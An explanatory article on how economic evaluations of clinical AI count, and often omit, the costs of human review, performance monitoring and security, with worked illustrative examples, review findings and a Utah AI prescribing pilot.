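# Counting the costs of oversight and security when judging whether an AI deployment is worthwhile

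## How an economic evaluation works, and where oversight and security enter it

An economic evaluation compares the costs and effects of two or more courses of action. Health services with limited budgets use it to decide which drugs, devices and ways of organising care to pay for. Analysts now also apply it to software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read chest X-rays or help to plan radiotherapy. A hospital that uses such a system pays people to check its output, monitor its performance and protect it from attack. These costs are additional to the price of the system, which can look low beside the salary of the specialist whose work it takes over. Whether the deployment is worthwhile depends on the cost of this oversight and security and on the harm they prevent, both of which can be counted with the ordinary tools of health economics.

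### Costs and effects compared with what would happen otherwise

Every evaluation compares the AI with what the hospital would do without it. This comparator is usually current practice, but it can be a rival product or nothing. The evaluation also needs a perspective, which determines whether it includes costs and effects for the hospital, the health system or society. The analyst then counts only the differences in costs and effects between the options.

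*Economic evaluation*, the UK government's guidance for makers of digital health products, uses a worked example to show why extra cost should be divided by extra benefit. An existing product detects 10 cases of type 2 diabetes. An extended version detects 12 and costs £60,000 more, or £30,000 for each additional case. Dividing £60,000 by all 12 cases would give a misleading £5,000, because the existing product already detects 10 of them. Likewise, when a clinician checks an AI's output, the evaluation should count only the errors caught that would otherwise have reached a patient.

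Analysts report these differences in several forms:

- A cost-effectiveness analysis measures the effect in a clinical unit, such as cancers found or heart attacks avoided, and gives a cost per unit.
- A cost-utility analysis measures the effect in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a common unit that allows comparison across diseases.
- A cost-consequence analysis lists costs and effects separately and leaves the weighing to the decision maker.
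- A budget-impact analysis estimates what the buyer will spend and save over its planning period, and so tests whether the buyer can afford the product, whatever its value for money.

Each form has its own weakness. *Cost effectiveness analysis*, from the same government collection, describes a trial in which a diabetes website cost £58 for each point by which it lowered patients' scores on a distress questionnaire. A manager can use that figure to compare diabetes websites, but not to compare a website with a scanner. Separate lists of costs and effects leave room for cherry-picking, as the guidance on *Cost consequence analysis* acknowledges. Budget forecasts can rest on savings that nobody has checked. In the example in *Budget impact analysis*, diabetes apps appear to save a US insurer $145 per patient per month, but the researchers never tested how much the result depended on the hospital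 admissions they expected the apps to prevent.

Another form of evaluation compares only costs. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on what to fund, accepts this where a technology is likely to give similar or greater health benefits at similar or lower cost. A similar method, cost-minimisation, was the most common type among the 20 evaluations of clinical AI that Voets, Veltman and colleagues (2022) reviewed. It suits a product sold as doing the same job at lower cost, but it assumes that the product does the job equally well. With an AI reader, that may be true only because a clinician catches its mistakes.

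### Putting a price on extra health

One QALY is one year of life in full health. To calculate QALYs, analysts multiply the years spent in a state of health by a score for that state, where 0 is death and 1 is full health. Five extra years at a score of 0.8 make 4 QALYs. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire, commonly the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Analysts convert the answers into a score using values supplied by members of the public.

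An AI that reads images adds or removes QALYs indirectly. Its accuracy affects who gets a diagnosis, the diagnosis affects who gets treatment, and treatment affects how long and how well people live. Few trials follow patients through all of these steps, so NICE asks analysts to link evidence from separate studies and to justify each link.

The standard summary of a cost-utility analysis is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

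ICER = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

A Dutch trial of help for smokers, which the government guidance on *Cost utility analysis* uses as its example, gives real numbers. Computer-generated advice combined with counselling from a nurse cost €806 more per person than usual care and added 0.02 QALYs. The ICER is €806 ÷ 0.02, or about €40,000 per QALY. The Dutch system was prepared to pay €18,000, so usual care won. (The computer advice without the nurse did worse still: it cost more than usual care and yielded fewer QALYs.)

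Net monetary benefit gives the same verdict as an amount of money. YHEC's *Net monetary benefit* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy in York, has the formula:

Net monetary benefit = (threshold × extra QALYs) − extra cost

For the smokers, this is (€18,000 × 0.02) − €806, or −€446 per person. A positive figure would have favoured the new programme.

When a technology improves health and costs more, the two measures always agree. They disagree when a technology saves money but makes health slightly worse, which could happen when software replaces a clinician. Suppose an AI triage tool saves a health system £100,000 a year but misses some disease, so patients lose 5 QALYs. Its ICER is −£100,000 ÷ −5, or £20,000 per QALY. A drug that costs £100,000 and adds 5 QALYs has the same ICER. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the drug's net monetary benefit is £25,000 and the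 triage tool's is −£25,000. A reader who saw only "£20,000 per QALY" could approve both. NICE's manual identifies less health for less money as a situation where a net-benefit figure is particularly informative.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold is the most that a decision maker will pay for one extra QALY. In principle it represents opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money. If a hospital can gain a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, spending £100,000 on an AI system takes 4 QALYs away from other patients, so the system has to add more than 4 to be worthwhile. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* distinguishes this from a threshold set as a policy choice, which may not match what the displaced care would have achieved. If the official threshold is too high, a service that follows it can lose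 more health than it gains.

The English threshold is a policy choice of this kind. Following a government decision, NICE raised its range in 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The new range covers technology appraisals, the route that most new medicines take. When NICE announced the change, it was still waiting to hear whether the government would extend it to the separate programme for devices, diagnostics and digital tools, so the threshold for an AI reader may depend on which route NICE uses to assess it. A higher threshold favours technologies that add health at a cost and counts against those that save money by giving up some health. At £35,000 per QALY, the net benefit of the invented triage tool above falls from minus £25,000 to minus £75,000.

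### Counting costs and effects that arrive at different times

The time horizon is the period over which an evaluation counts costs and effects. NICE wants it to be long enough to capture every important difference between the options, which usually means a patient's lifetime if survival differs between them. The choice of horizon can decide the result for a diagnostic tool. As Health Innovation Network's *Mindset-XR* explains, a one-year horizon leaves out any benefit or cost that falls after the first year, including most of the benefit of finding a cancer early.

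Short time horizons also distort the costs of oversight, in either direction. A three-month pilot includes the full cost of installation and training, which makes the AI look expensive. But the pilot will probably end before any serious security incident and before the system's performance drifts as patients, data or practice change, which makes the AI look safer and cheaper to run than it is.

Discounting gives less weight to later costs and effects so that those from different years can be compared. An amount X that occurs t years from now has a present value of X ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. NICE uses 3.5% for both costs and health effects. At that rate, £1,000 due in ten years counts as £709 today, and a QALY gained in ten years counts as 0.71. NICE may consider a rate of 1.5%, which would raise those figures to £862 and 0.86, but only if a technology restores full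 or near-full health to people who would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, and the benefits last for a very long time. Screening software will rarely qualify. Its costs start immediately and much of its health benefit comes years later, so discounting reduces the benefit by a larger proportion than the costs.

### The three layers of cost around a clinical AI

Three kinds of spending surround the licence fee.

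In **human review**, a person checks individual AI outputs before or after anyone acts on them. For example, a radiologist checks a chest X-ray that the AI has marked as normal before the patient goes home.

**Monitoring** means tracking how the deployed system runs, how accurate it is and what effects it has over time. Suppose a hospital replaces its mammography machines and the AI begins to flag more healthy women for further tests. A medical physicist who compares the recall rate each month notices the rise and has someone adjust the system.

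**Security costs** cover preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks or misuse, plus the expected loss from incidents that still occur. If criminals lock the server that holds a clinic's scans, the costs include the technicians' work to restore it, cancelled appointments and any delayed diagnoses.

Human review and monitoring together make up oversight. All three layers raise the extra cost in the formulas above. They also change the extra QALYs, because catching an error or preventing an outage spares someone harm. An analyst who takes an AI's accuracy from a study in which clinicians checked every result, but costs the AI as if nobody checked it, includes the health benefit of review and omits its cost.

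Official guidance covers the layers unevenly. NICE's *Infrastructure and service redesign* (2026) lists the kinds of cost involved in putting a technology into use, and one of its examples is the time existing staff spend monitoring an AI's performance. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for reporting economic evaluations. It covers the purchase cost and what that includes, and any further implementation and maintenance costs. It also covers whether the user remains free to make the care decision, which gives readers a first indication of how much human review to expect. Neither list has an entry for security.

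### One-off, recurring, fixed and per-case costs

Implementation costs are the one-off costs of connecting the AI to the hospital's image archive, testing it on local patients and training staff. Operating costs recur for as long as the system is in use. To compare the two, analysts spread a one-off cost over the years of use. At a discount rate of 3.5%, an installation that costs $100,000 and lasts five years is equivalent to about $22,100 a year.

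Total per-case costs grow with each image read, but fixed costs stay the same whether the system reads 10,000 images or 100,000. Each $100,000 of yearly fixed cost therefore adds $2 per image for a service that reads 50,000 images a year, and $10 per image for one that reads 10,000. The same AI at the same price can be worthwhile for a large hospital but not for a small one.

| | One-off | Fixed, every year | Per case |
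|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Integration, local testing | Technical support | Licence fee, if the supplier charges by image |
| Human review | Training reviewers | Auditing reviewers' decisions | Specialist time for each image checked |
| Monitoring | Setting up performance reports | Staff who study the reports and act on them | Confirming the true diagnosis in a sample of images |
| Security | Testing defences before launch | Security staff and tools, expected loss from incidents | Usually small |

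How costs are categorized depends on the contract and the time horizon. A supplier may charge a single fee, an annual subscription or a price per image, and the fee may or may not include updates and maintenance, so an analyst who adds maintenance separately without reading the contract can count it twice. Staffing costs are fixed over one year but can be adjusted over five. NICE cites Gold and colleagues (2022), in the literature review accompanying its list of costs, on how the time horizon affects which costs are fixed and which are variable.

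### An illustrative screening service

In an example with invented figures, a service handles 50,000 screening images a year. A specialist now reads each image in 5 minutes, at a cost of $3 a minute. An AI system could read the same images for a licence fee of $4 each.

| Illustrative figures | Per image | Per year (50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist reads every image | $15 | $750,000 |
| AI licence | $4 | $200,000 |
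| Apparent saving | $11 | $550,000 |

The $550,000 comes from a cost comparison that sets all three layers to zero. It assumes that patients do as well with the AI working alone as they did with the specialist.

It also assumes that freed specialist time is worth what the hospital pays for it. The AI would free about 4,170 specialist hours a year, but the hospital's spending falls only if it then pays for fewer hours. If its specialists are on salary and move to other work, its spending stays the same and the gain is the benefit of that other work to patients. Where specialists are scarce, that gain could be worth more than $750,000.

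The annual total makes the margin look wider than it is. A specialist's time costs $3 a minute, so the $11 saved on each image covers 3 minutes and 40 seconds of it. If a specialist spent that long checking each image after the AI had read it, the hospital would save nothing, even before paying for monitoring or security.

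## What published evaluations of clinical AI count and leave out

The screening service's apparent saving of $550,000 a year counts only the licence fee as a cost of the AI. Published evaluations of clinical AI often count little more. In *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues (2026) searched six databases up to April 2025 and found 117 studies with economic results. In most of them, the researchers concluded that the AI saved money or was good value. Only 28% of the studies included the cost of putting the system into use, and 57% included the cost of running it.

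### How often evaluations count the AI's own costs

One reason is that many of the tools are not yet in use. Godoy Junior and colleagues rated each tool on a nine-level scale of clinical readiness, and 63% of the studies concerned a tool at level 4 or 5, meaning it had little testing in real care. A tool that no hospital uses has no installation invoice or support contract, so analysts have to estimate these costs or leave them out.

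In an earlier conference abstract, *Beyond the Hype*, Godoy, Boverhof and colleagues tested this link on 73 studies. Of these, 83% left out implementation costs and 62% left out running costs. Studies of less mature tools had almost nine times the odds of leaving out implementation costs and more than four times the odds of leaving out running costs. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few studies (the 95% confidence interval for implementation costs runs from 1.9 to 45.5).

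Most evaluations of clinical AI are recent. For their 2022 review, Voets and colleagues searched two databases for articles from a five-year period and found only 20 evaluations. Nine of the 20 used a model to project costs and effects, and only four of those models looked more than a year ahead. El Arab and Al Moosa (2025) report in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* that a 2023 update still found too little detail about AI-specific costs. *Landscape and challenges in economic evaluations of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Kastrup and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 evaluations. Its table of economic characteristics lists each study's perspective, type of model and ICER, but not the components of the AI's cost.

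In the wider research on AI and quality of care, economic evaluation is rarer still. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, kept 275 records from a search that returned more than 43,000, and only four of those kept contained a formal economic evaluation. They also found little attention to monitoring models after deployment. Four is not a complete count of economic evaluations, because they filtered the records largely by automatic keyword rules and were looking for work on quality and safety.

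### Favourable results, assumed prices

In *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults*, Gao, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 evaluations of AI for people aged 50 and over. The AI saved money in 21, was cost-effective at the researchers' chosen threshold in another 17, and was not worthwhile in two. Thirty-two of the evaluations covered tools for screening, diagnosis or other assessment. Only six of those based the AI's cost on observed resource use, while 17 relied wholly or partly on assumptions and the rest drew on manufacturers, experts or earlier literature. The resulting estimates for machine-learning tools were usually between $0 and $20 per patient or procedure.

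El Arab and Al Moosa found a similar pattern in 19 evaluations from 2020 to 2024. Results were mostly favourable, but many of the studies left out the initial investment in infrastructure, software integration, or maintenance. The 19 still scored between 21 and 27 out of 28 on a general reporting checklist, and 8 or 9 out of 10 on a methods checklist. Gao and colleagues' 40 studies averaged about 86 out of 100 for method. Checklists like these cover the whole design of a study, so an evaluation that counts few costs loses only a point or two, and a high score is weak evidence that the costing is complete.

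El Arab and Al Moosa also suspect that static models, which hold an AI's performance constant, overstate its benefits because they leave out its learning over time. But if the AI improves as it learns, a static model understates its benefits. The model overstates them if performance worsens through drift, and it also omits the cost of the monitoring that would catch the drift. As of 2024, Elvidge and colleagues knew of no clinical AI that had become more effective by learning from use.

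In *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 17 evaluations of AI for cancer screening, covering eight types of cancer. The main analyses suggested that the AI was cost-effective, but the results were inconsistent when the evaluators varied their assumptions. Implementation was among the topics they reported worst.

*A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Van Kessel, 2026) gives the least favourable count. Of its 98 evaluations, 36% clearly favoured the AI, as did 44% of the 51 high-quality ones. Gao and colleagues counted 38 favourable results out of 40, but they used a different test. Van Kessel counts an AI as clearly favoured only when it is at least as good on both cost and health and better on one of them. An AI that improves health at a higher cost is classed as undecided,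 even if its ICER is far below the threshold. Gao and colleagues call the same AI cost-effective, so the closest match to Van Kessel's 36% is their 21 cost-saving results, or 53%.

Carneiro's (2026) master's dissertation from Londrina, Brazil, *Análise econômica do uso da inteligência artificial na atenção à saúde*, applied a matrix of this kind to 18 evaluations in primary and secondary care. Carneiro classed AI as cheaper and better in ten of them, based on the evaluations' own conclusions, but judged that the results of 11 of the 18 do not clearly support those conclusions.

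| Review | Evaluations | Verdict on the AI | Finding about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godoy Junior and colleagues | 117 | Mostly cost-saving or cost-effective | 28% count implementation, 57% count operation |
| Van Kessel | 98 | 36% clearly favourable | No support yet for forecasts of savings in the hundreds of billions |
| Gao and colleagues | 40 | 21 cost-saving, 17 cost-effective, 2 neither | 6 of 32 assessment tools costed from observed use |
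| El Arab and Al Moosa | 19 | Mostly favourable | Only 4 include indirect costs |
| Carneiro | 18 | 10 cheaper and better | Infrastructure and information security often missing |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | Favourable, but unstable when assumptions vary | Implementation poorly reported |

The rows overlap. At least three evaluations appear in both Gao and colleagues' review and Carneiro's, so nobody should add the counts together.

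### Human review, monitoring and security in the reviews

None of the reviews that sort AI costs into categories has a separate category for human review, monitoring or security. El Arab and Al Moosa use four categories: buying the technology, implementing and integrating it, maintaining and supporting it, and indirect costs such as lost productivity. The time a radiologist spends checking AI output could fall under implementation or maintenance, or under none of the four.

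Gao and colleagues come closest to naming oversight, listing "administrative oversight" with software updates and technical support as examples of operating costs. They also mention staff time as a common component, but they do not say how many evaluations counted administrative oversight or staff time. Carneiro's dissertation comes closest on security. It lists information security among the costs that studies omit and recommends that future evaluations include it.

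The 57% of studies that count operating costs may include different things under that heading. One may count only a support contract, while another also counts the specialist who confirms each result. We therefore don't know what share of evaluations count the time clinicians spend checking results, the hours staff spend auditing a model, or the cost of defending it.

Patients and clinicians may care more about oversight than analysts do. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD defence C.A. (Carlos) Godoy Junior* (2026), a summary of the thesis behind the largest review, lists human oversight as a strong influence on whether people find medical AI acceptable. An evaluation that leaves out oversight may therefore estimate the cost of a service that nobody would agree to use.

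### What individual evaluations entered as the cost of the AI

Individual studies differ more than the averages suggest. The table lists six of them and, for each, the reviewers who describe how it treated the cost of the AI.

| Evaluation | What it entered as the cost of the AI | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer screening: managing nodules with AI | Nothing; the analysis excluded AI costs | Gao and colleagues |
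| Breast cancer screening: AI sorts women by risk | Zero, on the ground that the platform was open source or its cost negligible | Gao and colleagues |
| Colonoscopy in Japan: AI helps to find growths | 4,000 yen for the technology, in the middle scenario | Carneiro |
| Diabetic retinopathy in Brazil: AI supports grading | An exploratory figure | Elvidge and colleagues |
| Diabetic retinopathy in urban China: AI replaces manual grading | Resource use observed in the study | Gao and colleagues |
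| Atrial fibrillation in the UK: AI selects people to test | Not captured | Elvidge and colleagues |

The atrial fibrillation study is the source of one of the largest savings in El Arab and Al Moosa's review, up to £80.4 million over three years for the NHS and social services. That figure excludes the cost of the algorithm, which Elvidge and colleagues point out is unlikely to be free in practice. It also excludes the cost of checking the algorithm's output.

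A price of zero can be correct for open-source software, but using it still costs money because a hospital has to install it, test it on its own patients and make someone responsible for the results.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and photographs of the eye reveal it early. Second-hand summaries of a Brazilian study of it by Gomez Rossi and colleagues (2022) disagree about whether using AI saved money. Carneiro reports that the AI cost $25.82 less per patient and improved health very slightly. El Arab and Al Moosa report that it cost more, with similar QALYs. Kastrup and colleagues list an ICER of minus 91,760 reais per QALY, but a negative ICER can mean either that the AI cost less and improved health or that it cost more and worsened health. Anyone who intends to rely on the study needs its separate cost and QALY figures.

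The Chinese study, by Lin and colleagues (2023), had the better cost data and an unfavourable result. Carneiro lists a saving of $82.90 per person and a loss of 0.005 QALYs. Gao and colleagues attribute the unfavourable result to low wages, which meant that replacing human graders with AI saved little.

Two evaluations from 2026 did put a price on the AI. One of them, *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, concerns software that predicts deaths in intensive care. It uses a single price for the AI, 1.2 million South Korean won (about $890) for each admission monitored, and finds an extra cost of 619 won (about $0.46) per person. The second figure is much smaller because the evaluation models a whole population from the age of 19, most of whom will seldom or never need intensive care, and averages the net cost over all of them. Because the AI has a single price, a reader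 cannot tell whether the $890 includes nurses' time spent on false alarms. Even a large omission per admission would look small when averaged over the population.

*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* takes the hospital's perspective and counts the costs of both implementation and maintenance. The researchers compared 6,168 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, treated before the AI was introduced with 1,871 treated afterwards. The average cost of an admission fell from €26,517 to €24,630. This saved about €3.5 million across the 1,871 patients, which would pay for a good deal of oversight. But the comparison is weak because the baseline period starts in 2011 and the AI period ends in 2024, and a hospital changes in many ways over 13 years. If better antibiotics policy or quicker laboratory tests produced part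 of the saving, counting every cost of the AI would not correct the error.

### A randomised trial in which standard care cost less

Randomisation is the usual remedy for this problem, and one large trial has used it to study costs. In *Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Risk Analytics for Early Detection*, Malpass, Jones and colleagues report on 10,422 patients in a hospital ward. Some beds had a screen showing a continuously updated score for the patient's risk of getting worse. Clinicians could look at the score but did not have to act on it. Patients in the other beds received standard care.

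Costs over the whole admission differed by 10 to 22%, with standard care costing less. This was true both in the full group and among the patients most at risk of deterioration.

The analysis measured the hospital's charges (what it bills) and costs (what it spends) for treating patients during each admission. It did not include the price of the display or the time staff spent learning to use it. According to the trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, the researchers expected the display to reduce costs. They also intended to estimate the overall cost of implementing the platform and to model its cost-effectiveness in QALYs. The results that Malpass and colleagues report cover only admissions, so they are neither an economic evaluation of the AI nor a measure of what its oversight costs.

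The cost figures also don't prove that the AI made care more expensive. The researchers found that, among patients who changed beds, those who moved into beds with the display were sicker. Staff may well have wanted their most worrying patients under the extra watch, which is sensible nursing but makes the cost comparison unreliable. Malpass and colleagues add that early warnings could lead to earlier and longer treatment that benefits patients. If so, the extra spending is real, and its value depends on health effects that the cost figures leave out.

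Even a 10% difference in the cost of a hospital stay can be far larger than an AI fee of $20 per patient. Most evaluations with favourable results assume that the AI reduces later care, by avoiding procedures or catching disease early. An AI that leads to more care can make that assumption false, even if its own price stays the same.

### What the CHEERS-AI standard asks for

CHEERS-AI, the checklist that Elvidge and colleagues published in 2024, is meant to make such gaps visible. Of its 38 items, 28 come from CHEERS 2022, the general standard for reporting economic evaluations, and ten are new. Eight of the 28 carry an added note about AI.

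Four members of a 17-person steering group compiled the candidate items after reading two systematic reviews and the 41 evaluations in them. The group put 26 candidates to a Delphi study, which uses repeated surveys to bring a panel of experts towards agreement. It invited 119 people, of whom 58 answered the first survey, 42 the second and 31 the third. They scored each item from 1 to 9 for importance, and any item that averaged 7 or more after the second survey was included. Nine participants then met to discuss the remaining items, and 13 patient advocates commented on the wording. The list of invited groups includes methodologists, payers, clinicians, journal editors, funders, ethicists, patient advocates and industry, but not security specialists.

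Under item 14, authors should describe how they valued costs. The item's AI note covers purchase, implementation and maintenance, and the accompanying guidance gives the developer's work in installing or maintaining the AI as an example. Under item AI 10, authors should use the discussion at the end of a study to comment on what the AI needs in order to fit into practice, such as extra software or a new process for collecting data, and on what this means for interpreting the cost-effectiveness results.

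None of the 38 items in CHEERS-AI lists human review, monitoring after deployment or security as a cost. An author could satisfy item 14 by pricing the licence and the updates, and item AI 10 with a paragraph on the need for clinicians to check the output, without ever estimating what the checking costs. This is because CHEERS-AI guides reporting and, as Gao and colleagues note, does not tell analysts how to build the features of AI into an evaluation. They also find that few researchers use it so far.

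Five members of the steering group tried the checklist on nine randomly chosen published evaluations. For five of the items, none of the nine reported the information adequately. The group took this as a fault in the literature and left the checklist essentially unchanged. The trial tested the checklist for assessing published evaluations but not for reporting new ones, since nobody had yet used it to write one up.

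### When missing costs would change the verdict

Leaving out costs changes an evaluation's conclusion only if the missing costs are large enough. An AI that appears worthwhile stops being so if the missing costs per patient exceed its net monetary benefit per patient. A claim that an AI saves money fails if the missing costs exceed the saving. The next table applies both tests to cost and QALY figures that Carneiro collected, assuming thresholds of $100,000, €25,000 and 5 million yen per QALY.

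| Evaluation | Extra cost per patient | Extra QALYs | Missing cost that ends the saving | Missing cost that ends the value for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Italy | −€14.34 | 0.027 | €14 | About €690 |
| Colonoscopy, Japan, less experienced doctors | −¥4,392 | 0.02952 | ¥4,392 | About ¥152,000 |
| Colonoscopy, Japan, experienced doctors | ¥3,095 | 0.00094 | No saving to lose | About ¥1,600 |
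| Melanoma detection, US | −$8.68 | 0.00031 | $9 | About $40 |
| Retinal screening, US, over 5 years | −$301 | 0.000 | $301 | About $300 |
| Retinal screening, US, another model | −$485.92 | −0.002 | $486 | About $290 |

In Italy, the result depends mainly on the health gain. Omitting €15 of costs would be enough to erase the claimed saving, but the missing costs would have to reach almost 50 times the reported saving before the AI became poor value. An analyst who forgot the monitoring budget there would miscalculate the cost but very probably still make the right decision.

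The Japanese rows concern the same kind of AI at the same price. It helps less experienced doctors find so much more that no plausible omitted cost would change the verdict. Experienced doctors gain little from it, so an extra cost of about 1,600 yen per patient, or 40% of the price of the technology, would reverse the verdict.

Where the AI replaces a specialist and health stays the same, each dollar of cost left out of the evaluation reduces the benefit by a dollar. The $301 saving in the US retinal evaluation covers five years. If patients attend once a year, that is about $60 a visit, or 20 minutes of checking at the invented screening service's rate of $3 a minute. Quickly confirming each result would leave some of that saving, but a full second reading might not. For the melanoma tool, three minutes of checking per patient would cancel the saving, and about 13 minutes would make it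 poor value. In the last row, the AI costs less but produces less health, so it stops being worthwhile while it still saves the payer about $200 per patient.

Some researchers calculate the highest price at which their AI remains worthwhile. El Arab and Al Moosa collect three such ceilings from cancer screening: about $19 per colonoscopy for AI that judges whether a growth needs removing, $318 per mammogram for AI that estimates a woman's risk, and $1,240 per scan for AI that finds lung nodules. They describe the lung tool as saving $68 per patient and remaining cost-saving up to $1,240. These figures conflict, because a price increase of about $68 would cancel the saving. The $1,240 is more plausibly the price above which the extra health is no longer worth the money. The colonoscopy ceiling is the tightest, since all the AI's costs have to fit within $19, which would pay for a little over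 six minutes of a specialist's time at $3 a minute.

The number of patients matters too, because much of the missing cost is fixed. El Arab and Al Moosa describe a Norwegian pilot with 33 women that cut the cost of retinopathy screening from about $273 to $131 per patient, a saving of $142. If a clinic spent $100,000 a year on staff and tools to monitor the system, it would need to screen about 705 patients a year to break even.

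Some omissions do not favor the AI. Costs that both options share cancel out, such as the doctor's time for a colonoscopy done with or without the software, or the protection a hospital already has to give its image archive. Some evaluations also leave out benefits. Only four of El Arab and Al Moosa's 19 counted indirect costs, including those an AI might avoid. Adding the cost of review while keeping the accuracy of an AI that worked alone would also understate the AI's value, because the reviewer catches errors. An AI with a high price can still be worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found five evaluations in which the AI cost more than $100 per patient and was still cost-effective or cost-saving.

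Missing costs are most likely to undermine an evaluation when software takes over a specialist's reading, accuracy stays about the same, and the only benefit is a modest saving on labour. This is often the case in retinopathy screening, and it is the case for the invented screening service.

### Adding implementation and support to the screening service

Suppose that connecting the AI to the image archive and testing it on local patients costs $300,000, that the system lasts five years, and that technical support costs another $50,000 a year. At a 3.5% discount rate, the upfront cost is equivalent to about $66,400 a year.

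| Illustrative figures | Per image | Per year (50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent saving, licence fee only | $11.00 | $550,000 |
| Integration and local testing, spread over five years | −$1.33 | −$66,400 |
| Technical support | −$1.00 | −$50,000 |
| Saving before review, monitoring and security | $8.67 | $433,600 |

The AI still appears to save money, because the new costs are spread over 50,000 images. A smaller hospital that reads 10,000 images a year would save $110,000 on reading but pay the same $116,400 for installation and support, so it would lose $6,400 a year. The break-even volume is about 10,600 images a year, before counting the cost of checking the AI's reports.

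## Defining the comparison: whose costs, which alternative, how much oversight

The screening service breaks even at about 10,600 images a year only if nobody checks the AI's reports. Having a specialist check some or all of them changes both the cost and the number of errors that reach patients, so the hospital is then considering a different option, even though the software is the same. An evaluation therefore has to define the AI and its oversight together, then decide what to compare them with and whose costs to count.

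### The AI and its oversight as one option

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An economic evaluation also needs to estimate that reduction.

Oversight can be divided into at least three layers. Two, real-time and systemic oversight, correspond to human review and monitoring. In the third, compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a compliance officer might order retraining after reports from patients.

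Hospitals can buy different amounts of oversight. For an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans, one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. The hospital decides how much time each of them gets. Two hospitals with the same software but different staffing will have different costs and miss different numbers of bleeds.

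An evaluation should describe who checks which outputs, whether they do so before or after anyone acts on them, how long they have, and what they can do about an error. Stating that a clinician reviews the output is not enough. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make staff responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Such oversight may cost as much as effective oversight.

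### Comparing levels of oversight in order of cost

Care without the AI, AI alone, AI with selective review and AI with full review are separate options. Analysts rank them by cost and drop any option that costs more and produces less health than another. They then calculate the ICER of each remaining option against the next cheaper one. The best choice is the most expensive option whose ICER is below the threshold.

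Suppose a skin clinic sorts photographs of moles and has four options, with invented figures.

| Illustrative option | Cost per year | QALYs gained over AI alone | ICER against the next cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $300,000 | 0 | |
| AI, with a specialist checking uncertain cases | $450,000 | 6 | $25,000 |
| AI, with a specialist checking every case | $700,000 | 7 | $250,000 |
| Specialist without AI | $800,000 | 4 | None: costs more and gains less than either reviewed option |

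An analyst who compares the fully reviewed AI only with the specialist finds that it saves $100,000 and adds 3 QALYs. At a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, its net monetary benefit is $400,000, so the clinic would adopt it. But if staff checked only the uncertain cases, the net monetary benefit over the specialist would be $550,000. Checking every case instead costs another $250,000 and adds one QALY, a net loss of $150,000 a year that the analyst's comparison misses.

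Bundling can also hide that a worthwhile layer of oversight is missing. AI alone has $100,000 more net benefit than the specialist, because it saves $500,000 and loses 4 QALYs worth $400,000. A clinic that saw only this result might install the AI without review and miss another $450,000 of net benefit from checking the uncertain cases.

Selective review works only if the AI is usually uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose it is often confident in its errors, so checking the uncertain cases adds 1 QALY instead of 6. That step now costs $150,000 per QALY, while the step from selective to full review costs $250,000 for 6 QALYs, or about $41,700 each. When the step to a more expensive option costs less per QALY than the step before it, analysts drop the option in between, a rule called extended dominance. They then compare full review with AI alone, which gives $400,000 for 7 QALYs, or about $57,000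 per QALY. Full review is then the best choice.

The hypothetical screening service has the same four options. After paying for the licence, installation and support, it can spend $433,600 a year on review before the AI costs as much as the specialist does now. Suppose that under selective review the AI passes one image in five to a specialist.

| Illustrative option | Images a specialist checks each year | Most the hospital can spend per checked image | Specialist time that buys |
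|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | | |
| AI with selective review | 10,000 | $43.36 | About 14 minutes |
| AI with full review | 50,000 | $8.67 | Just under 3 minutes |

These ceilings exclude any spending on monitoring or security. They also reflect only cost, so an option under its ceiling can still be the wrong choice if it lets too many errors through.

### Oversight that loosens with volume: acne prescriptions in Utah

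In some deployments the level of oversight changes over time. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and the patient's answers to a questionnaire. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Then, until about the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample of cases.

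Published accounts of the Utah pilot differ on how much physician review it requires, which affects the cost. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each early prescription, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a company post that describes two physicians approving independently, then reviews at least weekly, then a 10% sample each month. The post adds that a physician reviews every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, so it would end nearer the 600th.

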